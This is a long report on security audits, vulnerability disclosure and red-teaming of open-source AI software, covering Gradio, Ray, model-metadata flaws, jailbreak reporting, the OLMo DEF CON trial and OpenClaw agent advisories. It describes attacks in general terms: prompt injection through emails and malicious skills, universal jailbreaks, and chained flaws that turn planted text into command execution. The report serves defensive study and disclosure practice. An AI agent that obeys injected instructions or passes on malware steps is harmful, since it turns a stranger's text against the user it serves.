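Gradio, which Hugging Face maintains, lets people build a web page for using a model with a few lines of Python. *A Security Review of Gradio 5* (Hugging Face, 2024) counts more than 470,000 Gradio apps on the company's hosting service. The Gradio team had previously patched flaws as people reported them, but for version 5 it hired Trail of Bits to look for them before release.

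| | safetensors, 2023 | Gradio, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | File-loading library, its Python interface and the converter | Web server, link-sharing service and build pipeline |
| Effort | 2 person-weeks | 4 weeks |
| High | 0 | 8 |
| Medium | 3 | 1 |
| Low | 3 | 11 |
| Informational | 3 | 6 |
| Undetermined | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 27 |
| Result of the fix review | 9 resolved, 1 impracticable | All "sufficiently addressed" |

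The Gradio counts come from Trail of Bits' project page, *Hugging Face Gradio* (2024). The safetensors and Gradio audits had fairly similar numbers of findings per week, but the Gradio findings were much more serious. This is unsurprising, since safetensors is a small library that reads one kind of file, whereas Gradio accepts uploads and requests from strangers.

According to Trail of Bits' *Auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's ML GUI framework* (2024), six of the eight high-severity findings were in the server program. Depending on how a user had set up the server, an attacker could read files on the machine, send requests into its internal network, or take over the account of someone who visited a malicious website.

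The other two were in the service that gives a Gradio app a public link, which sends visitors' traffic through servers that the Gradio team runs. A faulty web server setting let the auditors take complete control of one of these servers. An attacker who did the same could have recorded the uploads and chatbot conversations of everyone using a shared link. A tester who ran Gradio only on their own computer would probably have missed the faulty setting, so a small project that commissions an audit should include any servers it operates.

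Trail of Bits checked the fixes before Gradio 5 came out on 9 October 2024. Because Gradio's users often have no web experience, the auditors and the Gradio team looked for defaults that would protect people who never change the settings. The team also deleted old code, added scanners to its routine checks and began fuzzing important functions (feeding them large amounts of unusual input), a method that had already found faults during the audit.

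Other people continued to find flaws in Gradio. On 7 July 2024, the month of the audit, GitHub Security Lab (2024) told the team that outsiders could steal secrets from Gradio's automated build system and gain write access to the project's code. The team took 23 days to acknowledge the report, and the advisory came out on 25 September. The auditors had also examined the build system, but rated none of their findings there above Low. In 2026, Tenable's *Gradio* described another High flaw, which let visitors to some apps steal the owner's Hugging Face access token. The auditors may have overlooked it, or the team may have introduced it after the audit.

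### ShadowRay

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads computing work across a cluster of machines. Companies use it to train and run large models, and the company Anyscale maintains it. In late 2023, the security companies Bishop Fox and Protect AI and the researcher Sierra Haex reported five vulnerabilities in Ray, and Anyscale fixed four.

The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, let anyone who could reach Ray's dashboard over the network submit jobs without logging in. A job can contain any code, so a stranger could use one to take over the cluster. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8.

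Anyscale argued in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that Ray's missing login was not a vulnerability, "or even a bug", because Ray is designed to run whatever code its users send it. The company placed the security boundary outside the cluster, so operators had to keep strangers off the network. Anyone inside the boundary already had permission to run code and gained nothing from the missing login. Anyscale also feared that users would rely too much on a login and neglect to secure the network. But it accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication in a future release.

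The CVE record is tagged "disputed" because Anyscale rejected the report. According to Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*, many scanners ignore disputed records, and OSV, Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, did not list this one at the time. In March 2024, Oligo reported that attackers were using the flaw and that it had found hundreds of compromised clusters, many of them secretly mining cryptocurrency. Some held passwords and keys to cloud accounts, company databases and payment services.

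Oligo also reported thousands of compromised servers. The two figures are compatible because one cluster contains many machines, but both come from Oligo's own research.

Oligo's evidence for when the campaign started is weaker. The earliest miner it noticed dated from 21 February 2024, but it traced the campaign to 5 September 2023 because an internet address involved had been accepting connections since then, which doesn't prove that anyone had broken in. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks, also gives September 2023 but relies on a single source for the date. Oligo had a commercial interest in the story because it sells software for detecting this kind of attack, although the stolen credentials it describes would be serious even in a much smaller campaign.

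TechTarget reported that Anyscale had received no reports of exploitation. In *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, published on 27 March 2024, Anyscale acknowledged Oligo's claim, described the clusters as misconfigured and released a tool that checks whether outsiders can reach a cluster. The company warned that the tool could miss an open connection on some networks.

In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe a new campaign against Ray by different attackers, whose software spread from one cluster to the next. They put the number of Ray servers open to the internet at more than 200,000 in one passage and more than 230,000 in another, compared with a few thousand in their earlier research. Attackers had compromised only some of these servers, and others were decoys that researchers use to watch attackers. Ray's growing popularity may also explain part of the increase. Even so, documentation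 and a checking tool had clearly not kept Ray off the public internet.

Anyscale released Ray 2.52.0 on 26 November 2025, almost exactly two years after it had promised authentication. The release let operators require a secret token, but the feature was off by default. VulnCheck, a company that can assign CVE identifiers, listed that default as a new vulnerability with a score of 9.3. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351* (2025) lists the new identifier as rejected, partly because it conflicted with the original flaw's identifier. According to Ray's documentation, version 2.59 turns the token on by default for local clusters, the kind a developer starts on their own machine. In October 2026, OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) still marked the original flaw as disputed.

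### When an unsafe default is a vulnerability

Anyscale had a reasonable case, because the missing login broke no security rule that the project had set. Ray's documentation made operators responsible for security, and the project never claimed that Ray checked who was sending jobs. But maintainers write these rules themselves, so any project could dismiss a missing login by declaring that its software belongs on a safe network.

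People also used Ray in ways that didn't fit the assumption. Oligo Security says Ray's own guide to running it on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines, encouraged people to expose the dashboard. The industry experts Oligo spoke to didn't know that the dashboard accepted jobs. Anyscale's hosted version of Ray had authentication switched on, so the company evidently thought a login was worth having on the clusters it ran itself, which weakens its argument about false confidence.

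Running Ray on a private machine did not reliably protect it either. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026), a post on Anyscale's blog, describes a separate flaw, fixed in version 2.52.0, that let a malicious website attack Ray through the browser of a developer who was running it. In August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to exploit, and Saglam advised users of older versions to upgrade and enable the token.

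Anyscale had practical reasons to hesitate, because requiring a login could have broken existing installations. An operator who opens a control panel to the internet against a clear warning also bears some of the blame. The fairest test seems to be whether strangers can control the software after a user follows the project's ordinary installation instructions. If they can, the default is a vulnerability, even if a separate security page warns about it. If the user had to remove a protection first, the mistake is mostly the user's. By this test, Ray's default on Kubernetes is a vulnerability if Oligo describes the guide correctly.

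The dispute made it harder for users to get a clear warning, which they needed whichever side was right. GitLab's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), an entry in a database that scanners use, lists every version up to 2.49.2 as affected, with no solution available. The OSV record lists only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. Someone running a version between 2.8.0 and 2.49.2 could get opposite results from two scanners. A maintainer who considers a behaviour intentional can still publish an advisory that explains who is at risk and how to check.

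### Code hidden in model metadata

Safetensors removed executable instructions from the part of a file that stores a model's numbers. But models also come with metadata, settings that a library uses to assemble them, and a library can handle those settings unsafely too.

In April 2025, the security company Palo Alto Networks notified NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple of a vulnerability in three open-source Python libraries: NeMo, Uni2TS and FlexTok. According to TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked*, all three passed metadata to the same outside library, which created whatever objects the metadata named. An attacker could therefore put code in the metadata that would run when someone loaded the model. Pickle files pose much the same danger, but storing the model's weights in a safer format would not have prevented this attack.

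Apple updated FlexTok in June, Salesforce fixed Uni2TS in July, and NVIDIA fixed NeMo in version 2.3.2 by the end of July. As of December 2025, Palo Alto Networks had seen no attacks using the flaws, despite TechRadar's headline.

The NVIDIA and Salesforce flaws had the same cause, but NVIDIA rated its flaw 7.8, while Salesforce's has a score of 9.8. The Salesforce flaw was fixed in July 2025 but has a 2026 identifier, CVE-2026-22584. Users who relied on scanners may have waited about half a year to learn that they needed the update.

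### Half the reported flaws unfixed

Ayala and Garcia collected a larger sample of 6,427 reports from huntr, a bug bounty platform for open-source AI projects, for their poster at a 2025 IEEE security conference, *Towards Understanding Bug Bounties for AI/ML Open-Source Vulnerabilities in GitHub Repositories*. Among AI and machine-learning vulnerabilities with a severity rating, 49.5 percent remained unfixed after disclosure, compared with 0.3 percent in other kinds of software.

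That difference is probably too large to take at face value. The AI reports date from September 2023 to February 2025 and the others from September 2021 to September 2023, so maintainers had more time to fix the older flaws. Huntr also changed owners and began to specialise in AI between the two periods. If it had previously published reports mainly after a fix, nearly all the older flaws would appear patched for that reason alone. The poster's results are preliminary, and its figures are inconsistent. The slide lists 0.03 percent of the non-AI flaws as unpatched, while the text implies 0.3 percent.

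The most common types of flaw were path traversal (11.3 percent), in which a request reaches files outside the permitted folder, and faulty access control (7.6 percent). Both are familiar problems with well-known remedies, so they don't obviously support Ayala and Garcia's suggestion that AI flaws are harder to patch. A shortage of maintainers' time seems at least as likely an explanation.

Review took 85.7 days on average, and 81.5 percent of the AI reports took between one and three months. That concentration may reflect a 90-day deadline more than the difficulty of the work. The National Vulnerability Database was missing 44.4 percent of the AI vulnerabilities with CVE identifiers, so tools that depended on it could not warn users about them.

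### Which projects get examined

These projects are not a random sample of AI software. Safetensors had three sponsors and security as its main selling point, so its code was probably better than average before the audit. Hugging Face could afford to have Gradio examined and was willing to publish the results. Projects with embarrassing audits may keep them private, and most small projects have not been audited.

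Attacks are concentrated in a different group. Ray clusters contain expensive processors, and anyone can find an exposed one by scanning the internet. Stealing files from a student's laptop through a malicious model leaves much less evidence for a security company to count. Huntr's reports come from projects where someone who found a vulnerability could expect payment.

Gradio's eight High findings and huntr's 49.5 percent are therefore not reliable estimates for an average small project, which could be better or much worse. The cases are more useful for deciding where to look. A tester starting on an unfamiliar AI project could reasonably begin with what it does when it loads a model, its conversion scripts, the servers its developers run and the access it gives to users who haven't logged in.

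## Reporting faults in model behaviour, 2023 to 2026

Anyscale could add a login to Ray, and Chainlit could stop its server from exposing files, but a maintainer whose assistant invents court cases may have no faulty line of code to correct, because the model acquired that behaviour in training. The model may also answer the same question correctly on the next try.

### Why software disclosure fits poorly

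One working demonstration is enough to show that a permission check is missing, but one bad answer from a model proves much less, because most programs choose a model's words partly at random and models are known to make mistakes. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is AI*, mention two cases in which lawyers filed court papers citing decisions that a chatbot had made up, and ask whether such errors fall within a system's known failure rate or are a sign of a deeper problem. To answer that, a finder has to measure how often the fault occurs.

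Maintainers have the same difficulty when they check a repair. If a model fails on a fraction p of requests, the chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. A model that fails on 14 percent of requests would still give twenty clean answers in a row about one time in twenty. To rule out a failure rate above 1 percent with the same confidence, the maintainer needs about 300 clean answers in a row.

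There may also be no patch to release. Developers can retrain the model, add a filter or reword its instructions, but these measures often make the fault rarer without ending it, and a stricter filter may also block harmless requests. People who have downloaded an open model keep the old copy until they choose to replace it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *FLARE-AI* that users of hosted models, by contrast, often can't see which version they are using, and that a finder may be unable to reproduce a fault once the company has dealt with it.

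One fault can also affect many models. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to produce something that its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. The jailbreaks combined simple techniques that were already public. Someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models would have to warn every company, and publishing on a date agreed with one company could endanger the users of the others.

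### Sorting a report

Two checks sort most reports. The finder first assumes the model writes the worst text it could, and asks whether the software would then let someone break a security rule. If so, the project has a defect, however well the model usually behaves. If not, the finder sends the same material to the same model without the project's software and compares how often the fault appears.

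| Kind of report | What the checks show | Invented example | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project defect | Bad model output would let someone break a security rule | A chat interface treats replies as web page code, so a reply can run a script in the reader's browser | The project, through its private security channel |
| Model flaw in the project | No security rule breaks, and the fault mostly disappears without the project's software | The project's instructions demand a source for every claim, so the assistant invents one when it has none | The project, in a public issue unless the details could help someone do harm |
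| Fault in a supplier's model | No security rule breaks, and the fault is about as common without the project's software | The model gives a wrong dose for a common medicine, whichever program asks | The model's developer, with a note to the project |

A fault that comes from a model's supplier is also a model flaw, but the project using the model usually can't repair it. A project that trains its own model counts as the supplier.

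Prompt injection is harder to classify. Suppose an assistant reads an email containing a stranger's hidden instruction to forward the user's bank statements, and obeys it. One view is that the model is at fault because it mistook part of the email for an order, and no small project can retrain it. The other view is that the cause hardly matters. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes this second view, in which a leak of private data is a vulnerability whether the attacker injected a database command or a prompt.

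The worst-output check supports the second view, because the program let the model send a private file without asking anyone. A maintainer could answer that the user had given the assistant permission to send email, much as Anyscale said that Ray's users were meant to run code. But a stranger used that permission, which the user had given for their own purposes.

A reasonable compromise is to report a project defect when injected text makes the program do something, such as send a file or run a command, and a model flaw when it only changes the words the user reads. If the same text also steers the model in other programs, the reporter should tell the model's supplier too. The choice matters most for agent programs such as OpenClaw, which can act on messages from strangers. Companies have not settled the question either. The disclosure policy of Cursor, which makes a programming assistant,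 does not mention AI vulnerabilities, but Piao and colleagues found that the company had patched a flaw that let prompt injection make its agent run arbitrary code.

### The OLMo trial

In August 2024 the organisers of Generative Red Team 2, an event at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, tested a system for reporting flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. McGregor and colleagues describe the event from the judges' perspective, since some of them judged the reports.

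The organisers defined a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and scope. They needed a stated purpose to test against, so they wrote a new model card, a document that sets out what a model is for and how well it performs. They deliberately overstated its claims. OLMo was supposed to support all common uses of a language model, while WildGuard, a separate filtering model, blocked harmful ones.

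Participants had to show that a flaw was important, that their evidence supported it and that the flaw contradicted the model card. Most of them typed prompts into a web page and then wrote an argument based on the answers. The system logged every prompt and answer, so participants could not hide attempts in which the model had performed well.

The judges likened each report to a small scientific paper. They did quick checks first and a full review only if the report passed. They returned most reports at the first stage because the flaw seemed insignificant. The most common problem was that a participant had shown a known type of failure once, but not that it happened systematically. Some hackers found this requirement frustrating because they are used to one successful break-in being enough.

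During the first day, the judges introduced two levels of reward, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants then began producing many individual jailbreaks, and by the end of the day the judges had stopped paying the smaller reward for them. One security engineer objected to both the original standard and the later change. After several conversations with the judges, he learned to build a systematic case and earned $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

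Another participant, who worked on policy, noticed that the model card seemed to promise legal advice. OLMo gave it readily and sometimes invented the details. The judges added a sentence to the card ruling out this use. Other documentation from the institute already ruled it out, but participants had not seen it. McGregor and colleagues say the change makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the lawyers' mistake. That seems optimistic, because the model would still give legal advice to anyone who hadn't read the card.

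The judges had expected WildGuard to block harmful requests outright. While going through the reports, they found that it only sent them back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse, which made jailbreaks easier. Participants didn't know this, so they couldn't tell whether they had found a weakness in OLMo, in WildGuard or in the connection between them.

The organisers had put the event together in three months, using four separate pieces of software. Participants had no way to label answers as safe or unsafe, which McGregor and colleagues consider the most valuable missing feature, and the automatic scoring confused people more than it helped. Spot checks found reports whose arguments did not match their data. Some decisions required knowledge of law or chemistry, and others depended on what the user intended or which country's customs applied. Staff and volunteers solved many of these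 problems by sitting down with participants, and the event would have failed without them.

A volunteer project can't staff a help desk like that, but it can limit the uses it supports. McGregor and colleagues suggest that an organisation unable to judge reports about some use of its model should consider prohibiting that use. For a small assistant, a short list of supported tasks would give finders something definite to test and give the maintainer a fair reason to decline other reports.

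### A standard flaw report

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed three changes for general-purpose AI systems:

- Researchers should use a standard flaw report and follow agreed rules of engagement.
- Companies should run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and give researchers a safe harbour.
- Shared infrastructure should pass each report to everyone the flaw may affect.

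In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel, two of the 34 authors, describe the shared infrastructure as a Disclosure Coordination Center. It would send reports to model developers, app makers, hosting services and government agencies, and decide how long sensitive flaws should stay private.

Longpre and Appel describe a flaw report that lists the system, timestamps, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the policies it violates and tags that help set priorities. For faults in a model's output, they recommend adding statistics on how often the fault appears.

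FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form with the same lead author, came out in 2026. Its core fields are the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact and the time. It also has optional fields for most of the other items on Longpre and Appel's list, and for session identifiers, location, affected people, evidence files and plans for publication. The table combines both sets of fields in a report on Fernmail, an invented open-source assistant that answers questions about a user's email.

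| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reporter | Name and email address of the finder |
| System | Fernmail 0.4.1, default settings, with an open model running on the finder's laptop |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:00 to 17:30 UTC |
| Type of flaw | Hazard: no known harm so far and no obvious use to an attacker |
| Description | Asked about the week's meetings, Fernmail lists meetings that a later email cancelled |
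| Steps to reproduce | Load the 100 attached email threads, each with one cancelled meeting. Ask for this week's meetings once per thread, in a new session |
| Frequency | 23 of 100 answers were wrong (95 percent confidence interval: about 16 to 32 percent). The same model without Fernmail got 4 of 100 wrong |
| Policy violated | The project's front page promises that Fernmail reads the whole thread before it answers |
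| Impact and priority | Wasted journeys and missed appointments; medium |
| Affected people | Anyone who asks Fernmail about their calendar |
| Session and location | Not needed for a local installation |
| Evidence | The threads, which use invented names, and all 100 answers from each test |
| Publication | Not yet public. The finder plans to open a public issue in 14 days |

The frequency row is the most useful to the maintainer. Since the model alone makes this mistake far less often, the cause is probably Fernmail's instructions or the way it prepares the emails. If Fernmail cuts off long threads before the cancellation, the fault is an ordinary software bug rather than a flaw in the model. The finder doesn't need to know the cause before reporting the fault.

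Before designing FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems. Three allowed anonymous reports. The forms ranged from 7 fields, on OpenAI's bug bounty form, to 53, on one from MITRE, and only two systems asked whether the finder had already published the flaw. Because finders wanted short forms and recipients wanted detailed ones, FLARE-AI requires about six answers and offers up to 30 fields, depending on the finder's earlier answers.

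One of its opening questions asks whether the report involves child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic. Possessing such material can be a crime, even as evidence of a flaw. The form stops these reports and directs the finder to the proper authorities. A tester who finds such material should not save it or attach it to a report elsewhere.

Finders can send a completed FLARE-AI report to several organisations at once or download it. A small project is unlikely to be on the list of recipients, so the finder would normally download the report and send it through the project's own channel. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, some of whom tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found. The researchers have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also acknowledge that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers.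 This is one reason FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, though a full coordination centre would find it harder to avoid keeping them.

### What companies accept

Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies with substantial AI products. They found no reporting channel at 96 of them (36 percent), and only 48 (18 percent) addressed AI risks in their policies. Eight percent of model providers lacked a channel, compared with 68 percent of companies selling data science and machine-learning platforms.

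The figures for particular faults have much smaller bases. They count how often the policies that addressed AI listed each fault as in scope or out of scope.

| Fault | Times named | In scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 9 (100 percent) |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 10 | 9 (90 percent) |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 (71 percent) |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 (45 percent) |
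| Jailbreaking | 11 | 3 (27 percent) |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 7 | 1 (14 percent) |

Companies were most willing to accept a report when the fault broke a familiar security rule or threatened their own property. They gave several reasons for rejecting other reports. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. OpenAI said that such problems cannot be "fixed directly", and Meta excluded faults that researchers can't reproduce consistently.

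These difficulties are real, but the exclusions leave out much of what reaches the news. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 percent of the public incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to companies in their study, while 5 percent of the companies accepted reports about them. The incident database relies heavily on media coverage, so it probably exaggerates the share of newsworthy faults. A company that doesn't mention AI may also accept these reports in practice, as Cursor did.

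The researchers drew their sample from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, and it consists of companies, not volunteer projects. They looked for reporting channels on company websites, on bug bounty platforms and through web searches. A volunteer project's only channel may be GitHub's private reporting, if a maintainer has switched it on, so the share of small projects without a channel could be well above or below 36 percent.

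### Legal protection for testers

A person can offer a safe harbour only for systems they control, so the protection a tester needs depends on where the software and the model are running.

Testing a local copy requires the least legal protection. The tester owns the computer, and an open-source licence already allows them to run and change the code, so a promise from the maintainers not to sue is reassuring but adds little. The model may have its own licence with limits on use, which the tester should read separately, and no safe harbour makes it lawful to produce illegal material.

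Anyone testing a hosted demonstration is using someone else's computer and needs permission from whoever runs it. CyberScoop reports that the US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would stop seeking charges against good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. That policy does not prevent private lawsuits or account bans, and it does not apply in other countries.

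It may not cover tests of model behaviour either, since getting a chatbot to give bad medical advice isn't obviously security research. Company promises can have the same gap. IBM's safe harbour policy (2025), for example, defines good-faith research as looking for "a security flaw or vulnerability".

In January 2026 the bug bounty platform HackerOne (2026) introduced a separate safe harbour for AI research. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised, not to take legal action and to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. They also agree to support a researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorised work. These commitments apply only to AI systems that the organisation owns or controls. If a small project runs its demonstration on a hosting company's servers, the maintainers can authorise tests of their own program but not attacks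 on the host.

The maintainers of a tool that calls a commercial model can permit testing of their own code, but the supplier's terms still govern the model, and the supplier can close the account that sent the requests. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to close researchers' accounts. Longpre and Appel add that terms forbidding "reverse engineering" or automated data collection can deter researchers if companies interpret them broadly. OpenAI invites good-faith hackers to report vulnerabilities in its systems, but that invitation may not cover jailbreaks, given the company's position on them.

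The simplest way to avoid the problem is to connect the tool to a local model and test only the project's own code. This works well for finding defects in that code because the tester can make the local model write anything. Measuring how the commercial model behaves still requires the supplier's permission. HackerOne advises researchers to ask about borderline conduct before they try it, and keeping the written answer could help later.

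A small project can write its own safe harbour in a few sentences. It should name the code and any demonstration server it covers, and state that testing model behaviour is welcome. It should also forbid reading other people's data or disrupting the service, and warn testers that the supplier's terms still apply.

### The dispute over jailbreak reporting

Barton-Cooper, who manages research at the AI safety programme MATS, and Gleave, who runs the non-profit FAR.AI, published their criticism in August 2026. They object that many AI companies have no official way to report a jailbreak, that existing programmes usually demand secrecy, and that developers grade reports themselves by unpublished criteria.

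Concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons were found only at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies required finders to apply for a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks the company had already fixed, unless it consented to publication. A finder might therefore be unable to tell the public what happened, and could not be sure they were allowed to warn another company whose model had the same weakness.

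Barton-Cooper also describes trying to report a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025. He sent the company's safety address redacted evidence that its model would explain how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. One unanswered email doesn't show how often this happens, and both critics work in the field that would gain from better channels. But their complaint is consistent with Piao and colleagues' finding that 8 of 11 mentions of jailbreaking put it out of scope.

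Google argues that a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work by people from several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both claims could be true. Blocking one class protects users from a known technique, even if the model remains open to others. Software companies accept vulnerability reports even though more vulnerabilities will follow.

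Secrecy is easier to justify here than in most software disclosure, because a published jailbreak could help someone build a weapon before the developer responds. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but they would let finders describe their work in general terms once the fault is fixed or a deadline passes. They also want exceptions that let finders tell governments and other affected developers, along with published grading criteria and an independent appeals process.

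Anthropic already runs a more open programme for jailbreaks that make its Fable 5 model assist with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Finders can tell other companies and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, but they receive no payment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to pressure from the US government, which had reportedly prompted the suspension of access to the model days after its launch. Their interpretation would explain why Anthropic keeps its programme for weapons-related jailbreaks much more closed.

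In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to grade jailbreaks, notify every affected developer and set an embargo, much as CERT/CC does for software. They regard FLARE-AI as an early step, but it depends on companies choosing to respond. The maintainers of a small assistant also depend on the supplier's response when someone reports a jailbreak in its model to them. They can pass the report on and, while they wait, change the default model or switch off the feature that exposes the fault.

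## OpenClaw and other agent software tested after wide adoption, 2025 to 2026

OpenClaw is an open-source agent program that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Most of its security testing began only after it was already widely used.

### From weekend project to mass use

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. The first version ran only on Macs and had no plugins, according to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on classifying agent programs. In January 2026 Steinberger renamed the program twice after Anthropic raised trademark concerns, and relaunched it as OpenClaw on 29 January. Within four days it had gained 60,000 stars, the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects they like. By 3 March it had more stars than any other software project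 there, and GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026) puts the total at about 388,000 by 26 August.

Steinberger was the only maintainer until January. When he opened the project to other contributors, it had no security response team. Anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish an add-on in ClawHub, the project's marketplace. OpenAI hired Steinberger in mid-February, and the project began moving to a foundation.

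The project made one important change early, switching in January from open access to "pairing first", in which the owner must approve a new contact or device before the agent takes instructions from it. Fort, in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, treats the switch as an admission that the project was still writing its security model while companies were already using the software. Pairing works only if the program can distinguish between contacts and enforce each one's permissions, and testers found many flaws in those checks. One, CVE-2026-32922, let the holder of a limited pairing token gain full administrative control.

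### The parts and what each one trusted

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), by Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu of Texas A&M University, describes how the program fits together and traces many of its flaws to assumptions in one part about another.

| Part | What it does | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | Receive messages from 15 messaging platforms and check the sender against a list of approved contacts | A sender's name shows who they are |
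| Gateway | Checks connections and carries messages between the other parts | Connected parts supply honest addresses and stay within their role |
| Plugins and skills | Add functions; a skill is mainly a text file of instructions for the model | The owner agrees with everything a skill tells the model to do |
| Agent runtime | Assembles the text that the model reads and passes on the actions it requests | Text from logs, file names and chat settings is only information |
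| Command rules | Decide which commands may run on the computer | The text of a command shows what it will do |
| Container | Runs commands in an isolated area, using a program called Docker | Whoever wrote the settings wanted the isolation to work |

A channel sends a message to the gateway, which passes it to the agent runtime. The model may respond with a request to run a command. The gateway sends that request to a process on the owner's computer, where the command rules apply. Commands that don't go to the container run directly on the computer and can access all its files.

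Thirteen of the early advisories describe the same flaw in how channels checked a sender's identity. Messaging platforms usually give each account a permanent identifier and let the account holder choose a name. These channels accepted the name as proof of identity, so a stranger who adopted an approved contact's name could give the agent orders. Developers had built each channel separately, with no shared function for checking identity, and repeated the mistake across platforms.

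OpenClaw's own tests missed the Telegram version of this flaw because one of them treated matching by username as correct behavior. When the maintainers fixed the flaw, they reversed that test's expected result. They also wrote a tool to replace usernames in existing settings with permanent numeric IDs, because the fix alone would have locked out legitimate contacts.

Skills could do harm without a coding error. One skill on ClawHub was presented as a tool for looking up financial data, but its instructions said that users first had to install another program, which was malware. The model passed this on as ordinary advice. Users who followed it ran the malware by hand, so OpenClaw's command rules never applied. Li and colleagues report that the security company Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub in early February, and that later reports raised the total to 1,184.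 Because malicious skills aren't defects in OpenClaw's code, figures based on advisories largely omit them.

### The 470 advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues analysed 470 advisories from 31 January to 15 April 2026 and divided them into three waves. The first brought 73 advisories by 16 February, about four a day. The second brought 150 by the end of February, more than twelve a day, while maintainers were still merging fixes from the first. The third brought 247 over the next six and a half weeks, about five a day.

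They call the first wave a coordinated audit, which seems doubtful because Fort also counted 73 published advisories in mid-February and found them credited to many separate people and groups. The first wave was probably just everything that finders had reported and the project had published by then.

| Part at fault | Late February | Mid-April | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 | 121 | 25.7% |
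| Channels | 35 | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command rules | 46 | 77 | 16.4% |
| Carrying out the model's requests | 40 | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container | 17 | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | 7 | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text the model reads | 5 | 11 | 2.3% |
| The computer's operating system | 0 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Connection to the model's supplier | 0 | 2 | 0.4% |
| Messages between agents | 0 | 1 | 0.2% |
| Total | 190 | 470 | 100% |

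The gateway had the most flaws and the largest number of serious ones. Seven of its advisories were Critical and 47 High, together 45 percent of its total. The container had 2 Critical and 14 High among its 39. OpenClaw had passed container settings to Docker without checking them, so isolation depended on nobody choosing a dangerous setting. The fix for one such flaw added 691 lines of code and removed 6, which suggests the check had been missing altogether.

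The command rules had the most advisories in February and the third most in April. Their count rose from 46 to 77, but finders were reporting flaws in the channels and the gateway much faster. The lower rank doesn't mean the command rules had become safer, because a part's share of the advisories depends partly on where people choose to look.

### How moderate flaws combined

Three of the gateway repairs fixed flaws, rated Moderate or High, that together let an attacker run any command on the owner's computer. The attacker first had to steer the model, perhaps with planted text. Two of the flaws then let the agent connect to an outside server and hand over its gateway access token. The third let anyone with such a token change which commands needed approval.

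Someone rating the third flaw alone could reasonably call it moderate, because an attacker would first need a valid token, but the token leak could supply one. Similarly, someone rating the leak might assume that the command rules would limit what a thief could do, but another flaw removed that protection.

Suwansathit and colleagues blame the fact that each part of the software made its own checks. The gateway checked whether a connection had a valid token, and the command rules checked whether a command was on the permitted list. No part checked the request as a whole to decide whether one that began with the model's output should be able to change the approval rules. They recommend attaching a record of its origin to every request and checking it at a common boundary. OpenClaw adopted a small version of this idea when it began labelling messages that one agent session sends to another,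 which it had previously stored as if the user had typed them.

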